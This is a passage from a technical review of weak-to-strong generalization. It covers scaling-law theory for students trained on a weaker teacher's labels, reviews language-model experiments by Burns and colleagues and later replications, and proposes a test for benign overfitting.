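Suppose α = 2 and θ = 1, so the eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9, .... The best exponent for a teacher is then 2αθ/(1 + 2αθ) = 0.8, which the teacher reaches when z_T = 0.2. Let n = 100,000, and let the student train on m = n^1.2 = 1,000,000 weak labels. If the student has 1,000 random features and a penalty of 10,000, its effective penalty is about 0.01, which is the tenth eigenvalue. The student therefore learns about ten directions, and z_S = 0.2.

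| | Tuned teacher | Underpenalized teacher | Narrow teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| Penalty | 1,000 | 0.00001 | about 316 |
| Directions learned | about 10 | about 100,000 | about 18 |
| Order of teacher's error | n^(−0.8) | constant | n^(−0.65) |
| Order of student's error | n^(−0.8) | n^(−0.8) | n^(−0.8) |

(At θ = 1 exactly, the error from unlearned directions also has a logarithmic factor.)

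A student trained on labels from a tuned teacher does not reduce its error at a faster rate than the teacher. Wu and colleagues show that this holds for every choice of student width, penalty and number of weak labels, because the best error exponent is the same for a student trained on weak labels as for a teacher trained on clean ones.

The underpenalized teacher fits the noise in its clean labels, and its error does not fall as n grows. Its student's error still falls as n^(−0.8), the best rate any method could guarantee for this class of functions from n noisy labels. With very wide models and v = 1, the deterministic equivalent gives errors of about 0.62 for this teacher and 0.0004 for its student, compared with 0.0003 for a tuned teacher. More generally, whenever a teacher's error comes mainly from label noise and its exponent is below the best one, some student improves the exponent.

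The narrow teacher's error has a different source. It comes mainly from chance errors due to having only 100 random features, and it would remain if the clean labels contained no noise. The student filters out most of it by learning ten directions where the teacher learned 18. But an improvement of this kind is not always possible. It requires θ above 1/2, a student wider than the teacher, and a teacher whose random features cause more error than the directions it failed to learn. If the unlearned directions were the main problem, a student that learned even fewer would do worse. Oliveira and Paquette's students face the same limit. (Wu and colleagues count errors from the teacher's random features as bias, whereas Oliveira and Paquette count them as variance.)

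The guarantee for the deterministic equivalent does not cover this example, because with 100,000 clean labels its error term is at least about 0.003, far above a student error of order 0.0001. The evidence for such rates comes from simulations. Wu and colleagues simulated a Gaussian model with 20,000 dimensions for one teacher of each kind, and the errors, averaged over 25 runs, closely followed the predictions.

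These results are compatible with those of Ildiz and colleagues, whose negative result compares weak labels with the same number of true ones. Wu and colleagues' student models achieve a better exponent than a badly tuned or narrow teacher, but not a better one than a well-tuned model trained on clean labels.

### Interpolation under power-law spectra

Requiring z_S to be below u rules out interpolation. A very wide student with a negligible penalty learns as many directions as its labels allow, so z_S equals u. The student then inherits the teacher's noise without reducing its order.

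This follows from the formula for Aᵢ. For directions far beyond the student's reach, sᵢ is close to zero and Aᵢ is close to h. An interpolating student with a power-law spectrum has H = (α − 1)/α, so h = α − 1, which is the factor Mallinar and colleagues found for tempered overfitting. Under such spectra, interpolation can reduce a teacher's error by a constant factor, but changing the exponent requires a penalty or a limited width. In the spiked model, by contrast, the share of noise that the student keeps goes to zero.

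Wu and colleagues state in their discussion of very wide models that a student with a very small penalty can improve the exponent for some sample sizes. This contradicts their Corollary 2, which requires z_S to be strictly below u. The calculation with h supports the corollary.

### How width and penalty trade off

Either a student's penalty or its width can limit the number of directions it learns. The table compares these two limits for students of the underpenalized teacher, again with one million weak labels. A penalty is negligible if it is small enough that only the width limits z_S.

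| Student width at n = 100,000 | Exponent with the best penalty | Exponent with a negligible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 46 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the best width is about n^(1/3), or 46 features, and wider students increasingly copy the teacher's noise. With a well-chosen penalty, additional width helps up to about 1,000 features and does no harm beyond that. Reducing the width and adding a penalty both lower the number of directions the student learns, but reducing the width also makes the random features represent those directions less accurately. This is why a penalized student that learns only about ten directions still benefits from having 1,000 features.

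Wu and colleagues also consider a student with unlimited weak labels. A fixed penalty then has no effect, so width is the only control, and the student has to be narrower than its teacher to improve the exponent. That conclusion depends on the penalty staying fixed. If the penalty grows in proportion to the number of weak labels, the effective penalty stays the same, and the student filters out noise as well as before.

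### The minimum student width

How wide the student must be depends on why the teacher errs. The underpenalized teacher has a million features, and a student with 1,000 features achieves the best possible exponent. The narrow teacher has 100 features, and a student with 100 features gains nothing. With 316 features and the best penalty, the student's exponent rises from 0.65 to about 0.73, and with 1,000 features it reaches 0.8.

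These widths are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The scaling laws leave out constant factors, so they cannot give the smallest width that works at a particular n. They also assume power-law spectra and cover ridge regression but not early stopping.

Oliveira and Paquette's formula for the teacher gives a lower limit on the error of students that stop early. For a target of degree k₀ in p dimensions, a network of width M with the best possible output weights has an error of order p^(k₀)/M, so a student of width M_S cannot do better than order p^(k₀)/M_S, whatever labels it trains on. If a teacher of width M_T already has the best output weights for its width, the student must be much wider than M_T to improve on the order of the teacher's error. To reach the square of that error, the student needs a width of at least order M_T²/p^(k₀). With 28 dimensions, a quadratic target and a teacher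 of about 22,000 features, that is roughly 615,000 features, ignoring constants. It is not known whether this width would be enough, because the student's own random features also add errors during training.

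## Whether these models describe fine-tuned networks

Unlike the student models in the preceding sections, fine-tuned language models do not have features that a theorist can write down. Their training also often stops after one or two passes through the data, perhaps before they have fitted every label. It is therefore unclear which of the four accounts, if any, explains the language-model results that prompted the theory.

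### The first experiments with language models

In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The models had to answer yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and science, find the best first move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a task called reward modeling.

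| Task | Student's training | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | 2 passes, with early stopping based on weak labels | above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | 5 passes over 50,000 puzzles | near 0 with the weakest teachers; can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size |
| Reward modeling | 1 pass | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

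On the language datasets, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. With the teacher held fixed, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess. The language trend fits the idea that extra features absorb wrong labels, but the chess trend does not. Neither trend isolates the effect of extra features, because larger models also learn more during pretraining.

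### Signs that students overfitted the weak labels

In reward modeling, students much larger than their teachers became more accurate at first, then began to lose accuracy well before the end of a single pass through the training data. Burns and colleagues used true labels to find the best stopping point, which no one could do in a real application. Stopping there raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling. On the language datasets, the gap recovered was 15 points higher than with training to the end and 10 points higher than with stopping according to the weak labels.

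This overfitting differs from interpolation. During the first pass, the student sees each input only once, so it loses accuracy by learning the teacher's systematic mistakes and applying them to new inputs. Students in the random-feature models of Medvedev and colleagues lose accuracy in the same way when they train too long on an unlimited supply of weak labels.

The second sign of overfitting was agreement between student and teacher on test inputs. Let q be the teacher's accuracy on a yes-or-no task. Let a be the share of inputs on which the student agrees with the teacher when the teacher is right, and b the share when the teacher is wrong. Then

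student's accuracy = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

agreement = qa + (1 − q)b.

With q = 0.7, a = 0.93 and b = 0.6, the student corrects 40% of the teacher's errors and reaches 77% accuracy, yet it agrees with the teacher on 83% of inputs. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the teacher's accuracy, and concluded that students were imitating some of the teacher's errors. They also found that larger students imitated fewer of these errors.

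Both findings need a comparison with the strong ceiling. On a yes-or-no task, b is the student's error rate on inputs the teacher got wrong. Many of those inputs are hard, so a student trained on true labels would get some of them wrong too. Larger students could have a smaller b because they are better at the task rather than because they are more resistant to wrong labels.

### Later replications

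*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) also found that the student recovered a large share of the performance gap between the models when its teacher was close to the strong ceiling, but little when the teacher was far below it.

Results on mathematics problems vary widely. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 student on answers from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on answers from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered 7% of the gap for Llama and 51% for DeepSeek on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 36% and 66% on the harder MATH benchmark. The 7% is too small to interpret, because the reported scores imply that the Llama teacher and ceiling were only about 5.6 percentage points apart. The student therefore gained 0.4 points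 on a test of 1,319 problems, where the standard error of a single score is about 1.2 points.

A high percentage of the gap recovered can also mislead when the student already performs well before fine-tuning. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a teacher that scores 43.1% on general-knowledge questions and a student, OLMo2-13B, that scores 73.8% before fine-tuning. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raises the student's score to 74.7%, and training on true labels raises it to 81.2%. By the usual formula, the student trained on weak labels recovers 83% of the gap between the teacher and the student trained on true labels, but the same formula gives 81% for the student before fine-tuning. The paper therefore measures progress from the student's score before fine-tuning, which gives 12%.

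The linear students in the theory start from zero weights, so they can learn the task only from the weak labels. A pretrained student, however, can outperform its teacher without learning anything from it. Burns and colleagues found that some chess students did worse after training on a very weak teacher's moves than they did without fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning as a linear model

The main argument for applying the linear theory is that fine-tuning may hardly change a pretrained model's weights. Let w₀ be the pretrained weights, w the weights after fine-tuning and f(x; w) the model's score on input x. Write g(x) for the gradient of the score at w₀, which lists how much the score changes when each weight changes slightly. If w stays close to w₀, then

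f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x)·(w − w₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the weight changes, with g(x) as the list of features. A model with seven billion weights has seven billion features, far more than the usual number of weak labels. Gradient descent on the squared error, run to convergence, then finds the smallest weight change that fits the difference between the weak labels and the pretrained model's predictions. The formulas for the minimum-norm interpolator apply, with the matrix of inner products g(xᵢ)·g(xⱼ) in place of XXᵀ.

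Whether overfitting is benign would still depend on the spectrum of these gradient features, which a researcher could estimate from unlabeled inputs before fine-tuning.

Xue and colleagues rely on this linear picture and cite work by Malladi and colleagues from 2023, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, as evidence for it. Malladi and colleagues tested 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved like a linear model on gradient features when they posed the task as filling in a missing word. That format lets the model reuse its pretrained output layer. The weak-to-strong experiments instead put a new classification layer on top, so the result may not carry over. (Burns and colleagues start this layer from the pretrained weights for the words "0" and "1", which should make it less disruptive than a random one.)

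A linear probe needs no such approximation. It freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on the network's internal activations. Burns and colleagues found that probes followed the same broad trends as full fine-tuning. They also tried probes on image models pretrained without labels, with AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the teacher:

| Student network | Teacher | Probe on weak labels | Probe on true labels | Gap recovered |
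|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

These students are linear, as the theory assumes, but they may not interpolate their training labels. A yes-or-no probe with a few thousand features usually cannot fit tens of thousands of arbitrary labels. It may outperform its teacher because it cannot fit all of the teacher's errors, as in the analyses by Charikar and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues.

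### Predicting a student's error from features

Xue and colleagues tested whether overlap between the teacher's and student's features predicts the student's error. They kept the student fixed, changed the teacher, and compared the student's test error with the norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, which can be computed without labels and measures how much the student can express that the teacher cannot.

| | Molecules | Text embeddings | Language models |
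|---|---|---|---|
| Student | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
| Teachers | 150 small transformers | 22 embedding models | 28 smaller language models |
| Tasks | three physical properties | two datasets of moral judgments | science questions, product reviews, commonsense reading |
| Student's training | linear output layer | linear output layer | all weights, one pass |

The 150 molecular teachers differed in width and were pretrained for 1 to 50 passes. The fully fine-tuned language models have no fixed features, so Xue and colleagues used activations from every layer of the pretrained networks and kept the coordinates with the highest variance.

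In all three experiments, the norm had a strong Spearman correlation with the student's error, so ranking the teachers by either one gave a similar order. For Qwen-7B, the researchers reported the best of 98 combinations of settings per dataset, but even the worst gave a correlation of about 0.6, so the choice of settings did not create the relationship. Among the smaller language-model teachers, the norm predicted the student's error much better than the size of the teacher's representation did.

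These results support the claim that feature overlap matters even when fine-tuning changes the whole network, but they are not evidence of benign overfitting. The theorem behind the norm holds whether or not the student fits its labels exactly, so a correlation cannot distinguish a student that fitted the errors harmlessly from one that never fitted them. It is also doubtful that the students fitted their labels exactly, because the molecular students were trained with a weight decay of 0.1, which acts as a ridge penalty, and Qwen-7B saw each example only once.

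The correlation may also simply reflect teacher quality. A better teacher leaves less for the student to get wrong, and its features tend to cover more of the student's, which lowers the norm. A measure of teacher quality alone could therefore rank the students fairly well. Comparing teachers with the same accuracy but different norms would be a harder test, since Li and Cai's examples show that equally accurate teachers can differ greatly in how much they help a student.

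### Assumptions about features and correct labels

Wu and Sahai's accuracy formula requires Gaussian features. This is probably a less serious problem than the similarity between real inputs, because a score that sums many small contributions is often nearly Gaussian anyway, and Xue and colleagues allow a much broader class of features. In the theory, the low-variance parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular, so a memorized mistake affects only the input it came from. But two wordings of the same question would share many low-variance features, and a wrong answer memorized for one would spread to the other. Interpolation would then do more harm near mislabeled inputs than predicted.

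The assumption that one favored feature determines the correct label also seems too optimistic. On a subset of the language datasets, linear probes that Burns and colleagues trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning, so a linear function of the final-layer features does not fully determine the correct label. Without a single favored direction, accuracy in Wu and Sahai's model rises from chance to some intermediate level instead of jumping to perfect. The benign-overfitting theorem of Xue and colleagues no longer applies either, because it requires a strong ceiling with almost no error.

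Slow convergence makes the predicted thresholds hard to find at any realistic sample size. A student that has recovered 50% of the gap could eventually become perfect, or it could already have reached its limit. The shape of the learning curve is easier to test. As long as sampling noise is the main source of contamination, the ratio of survival to contamination grows like √m, so four times as many weak labels should double it. A student with 65% accuracy should then reach about 75% with four times as many labels and 85% with sixteen times as many.

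The assumption of fixed features has the clearest evidence against it. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on weak labels, froze them, and trained new probes on true labels. These probes reached 78%, which closed 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the final layer. Calculations from the original final-layer features can therefore underestimate a student. The overlap formula could also misjudge which errors carry over, because training can make the teacher's mistakes easier to express too. The probe results do not refute the gradient approximation, which includes small changes in every layer. In the convolutional model of Oh and colleagues, the student improves because of the features it learns.

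### The loss function and the length of training

Most of the theory uses squared error, while language-model classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes low probability on the given label. How the two losses differ depends on the labels. If the teacher supplies a probability p between 0 and 1, the student fits it exactly with a score of log(p/(1 − p)). If the labels are 0 or 1, no finite score fits them exactly, so a linear student's weights keep growing, and their direction approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

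In Wu and Sahai's limit, where XXᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, every training input lies on the margin, and the widest-margin classifier points in the same direction as the minimum-norm interpolator. With fewer features, the two can differ. Cross-entropy gives wrong labels more influence late in training, which is how Oh and colleagues explain the decline in their students' performance.

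Short training matters more, because the theorems about interpolation do not apply to a student that still disagrees with many of its wrong labels when training ends. The theorems about early stopping and ridge penalties are more relevant to such a student. In the original experiments, the chess students came closest to training to completion, with five passes over the data and no early stopping.

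Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from explicit penalties. They tried stronger weight decay, dropout (which randomly disables parts of the network during training) and low-rank updates. The ridge theory, by contrast, predicts some benefit for a student that has learned its teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that their students were poor at imitating the weak labels, so such penalties might matter more for students that can fit those labels well. However, their early-stopping results show that the same kind of student did learn some harmful errors.

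### Errors that teacher and student share

The original teachers and students were pretrained on the same dataset, so they may have acquired the same misconceptions. A misconception common in the data could occupy a high-variance direction in the student's features. The student would then learn it from relatively few weak labels, however many spare features it had, and would imitate the teacher's errors instead of overfitting to them benignly. Wu and Sahai rule this out by assuming that a failing teacher's errors lie mainly along unfavored features.

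In one experiment, Burns and colleagues changed the structure of the errors directly by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated whether the teacher considered the answer correct. This made the weak label trivial to predict, and the average gap recovered dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002. The student's size and pretraining were the same, so making the teacher's errors easy to predict was enough to remove the gain.

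A second experiment used linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each teacher used only the first k features of a language model, while the student used all of them, so the student could copy any teacher exactly. The student improved little on its teachers. It became much more accurate than its labels when it was trained instead on true labels flipped at random, at the same error rates. When random flips were added to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features, the student averaged away the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it recovered roughly the teacher's accuracy before the flips.

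The teacher's features here are a subset of the student's, as in Wu and Sahai's model, but the 13,000 weak labels probably outnumber the features. In that case, the theory predicts that the student will imitate the teacher. Testing benign overfitting would require repeating the experiment with far fewer labels than features and a suitable spectrum.

The third set of experiments fine-tuned whole models on equally accurate labels with different kinds of mistakes. Students learned errors on the longest prompts very quickly. They often improved and then overfitted when the errors came from a real teacher, and often kept improving throughout when the errors were random. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than small models' errors were for their students, because future models will have learned a great deal about how people think.

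### The order in which networks fit correct and wrong labels

Early stopping helps only if a network learns the correct part of its labels first. *Reason to Rote* (2025) followed language models trained on addition problems, some labeled with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the right answer to nearly 100% of the mislabeled training problems, although they had never seen those answers. They memorized the wrong answers later.

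*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite order in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones in both small and overparameterized models, and larger models memorized faster. The models processed the whole training set at every step, and the proposed explanation is that a wrong label can then produce a stronger training signal than a correct one. Stopping training early would leave such a model reproducing the wrong labels before it had learned the correct ones.

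*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, using data that also included automobiles with unpredictable labels. It measured memorization by the share of automobiles misclassified in training, and generalization by accuracy on new images of cats and dogs. Large convolutional and residual networks generalized best after fitting every automobile label, and early stopping gave no visible benefit.

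This looks much more like benign overfitting than the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues measured in image classifiers. However, the unpredictable labels were confined to a separate kind of image, which may have made them easier to memorize without affecting predictions on other images. None of these three studies used a weak teacher's mistakes, which are more systematic and so more likely to carry over to new inputs.

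### Reweighting and filtering weak labels

If wrong labels harm a student, giving them less influence should help. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss. Let p be the teacher's probability for one of two classes, and let s be 1 or 0 according to whether the student currently favors that class. The student trains toward

(1 − α)p + αs,

where α rises during the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher gives a class a probability of 0.3 but the student favors it, the target at α = 0.75 is 0.825. The student is now training toward its own answer instead of the teacher's.

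With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced agreement with the teacher's errors, and it lowered the benefit of stopping training at the ideal time, rather than at the time chosen using weak labels, to about 5 percentage points. Learning from the wrong labels had evidently hurt these students' performance. However, the method relies on the student's own knowledge, and on certain datasets it helped little or even did some harm.

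Removing doubtful labels is a more direct approach, but a teacher's stated confidence is often a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels about which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

Shi and colleagues instead had the teacher answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which enough answers agreed. The share of the gap recovered by the Llama student on GSM8K rose from 7% to 99%. Stricter filtering eventually made students worse because it removed difficult questions. On MATH, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. They therefore had the newly trained student answer the discarded questions and added the answers on which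 it was consistent. This raised the recovered share further, to above 100% in three of the four settings.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, called a trust function, to estimate whether each weak label is correct. Its input is the teacher's internal activation at the last word of the teacher's answer. The trust function learns from a labeled dataset in a related area and then scores the teacher's answers on a different dataset. For example, it may learn from one general-knowledge benchmark and score answers on another. The student trains on the labels with the highest scores. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last three columns use the same number of training examples.

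| Student and task | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| OLMo2-13B, chess | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, chess | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The column for random weak labels is the most relevant to benign overfitting. If the teachers are about as accurate on the training inputs as on the test inputs, nearly half of the Qwen student's general-knowledge labels and over 90% of its chess labels are wrong. Yet it scores only 1.0 percentage points lower on general knowledge and 1.8 lower on chess than with true labels. The OLMo2 student scores 6.5 and 16.2 points lower. The Qwen student may have fitted the wrong labels harmlessly, or it may have learned little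 from them except how to format an answer, and these accuracies don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Filtering also does more than remove errors. In chess, most of its advantage over ordinary true labels came from which puzzles the filter selected. About 95% of the Qwen teacher's retained labels matched the recorded best move, and replacing the other 5% with the recorded moves slightly lowered the largest student's accuracy, from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chess engine rated many of the replaced moves as better than the recorded ones.

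Trust functions need some true labels, and they become less reliable when the form of the task changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A small labeled sample from the target task can help to choose a cutoff. If a share r of the n sampled labels above a fixed cutoff is wrong, the true share is at most

r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the observed error rate must be below 4.5% to guarantee a true rate below 10%. Choosing among many cutoffs weakens this guarantee unless the researcher corrects for the number tried.

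### A test for benign overfitting in a real student

A direct test needs true labels that the researcher hides from the student and uses only for evaluation. The teacher labels a pool of inputs that it did not train on, and the researcher splits the pool at random into training and test inputs, keeping different versions of the same question together. Three numbers then matter:

- F, the share of wrong weak labels in the training set that the student reproduces;
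- C, the share of the teacher's errors on the test inputs that the student repeats;
- B, the share of those same test errors made by an identical student trained on true labels.

The random split makes the comparison fair because the inputs the teacher gets wrong are equally difficult, on average, in both sets. B accounts for some of these inputs being hard for any student.

| F | C | Interpretation |
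|---|---|---|
| near 1 | close to B | benign overfitting, if accuracy elsewhere also holds up |
| near 1 | near 1 | imitation |
| close to B | close to B | the student did not fit the errors |

For example, suppose a teacher with 70% accuracy labels 10,000 training inputs and the student reproduces 2,900 of the 3,000 wrong labels. If the student repeats 35% of the teacher's errors on test inputs (C) and B is 30%, it has memorized nearly all the training errors but carried very few over to the test inputs. With 500 teacher errors in the test set, the standard error of C is at most about 2.2 percentage points. The researcher also has to check test inputs that the teacher got right, since memorized noise can cause new mistakes there.

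Training should continue well beyond the usual one or two passes, with F and C measured throughout. The extra fitting is harmless if F rises to 1 while C stays near B. If C rises with F, the student is learning a general rule for the teacher's mistakes, and training should stop early. Repeating the run with randomly flipped labels at the same error rate would separate the harm done by systematic errors from the harm done by label noise in general.

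Experiments should also vary the number of weak labels. If the student's features can express the teacher's errors, C should rise toward 1 as the labels begin to outnumber the feature directions with appreciable variance. If the features cannot express those errors, C should stay near B, and F should fall once the student has too few spare directions to fit the errors.

Student size is harder to interpret, because larger models have usually learned more in pretraining. Comparing C with a separate B for each size removes part of this difference. A researcher could also use a single pretrained model and vary only the number of weights that fine-tuning can adjust. If spare features absorb the errors, making more weights adjustable should bring C closer to B while F stays near 1.
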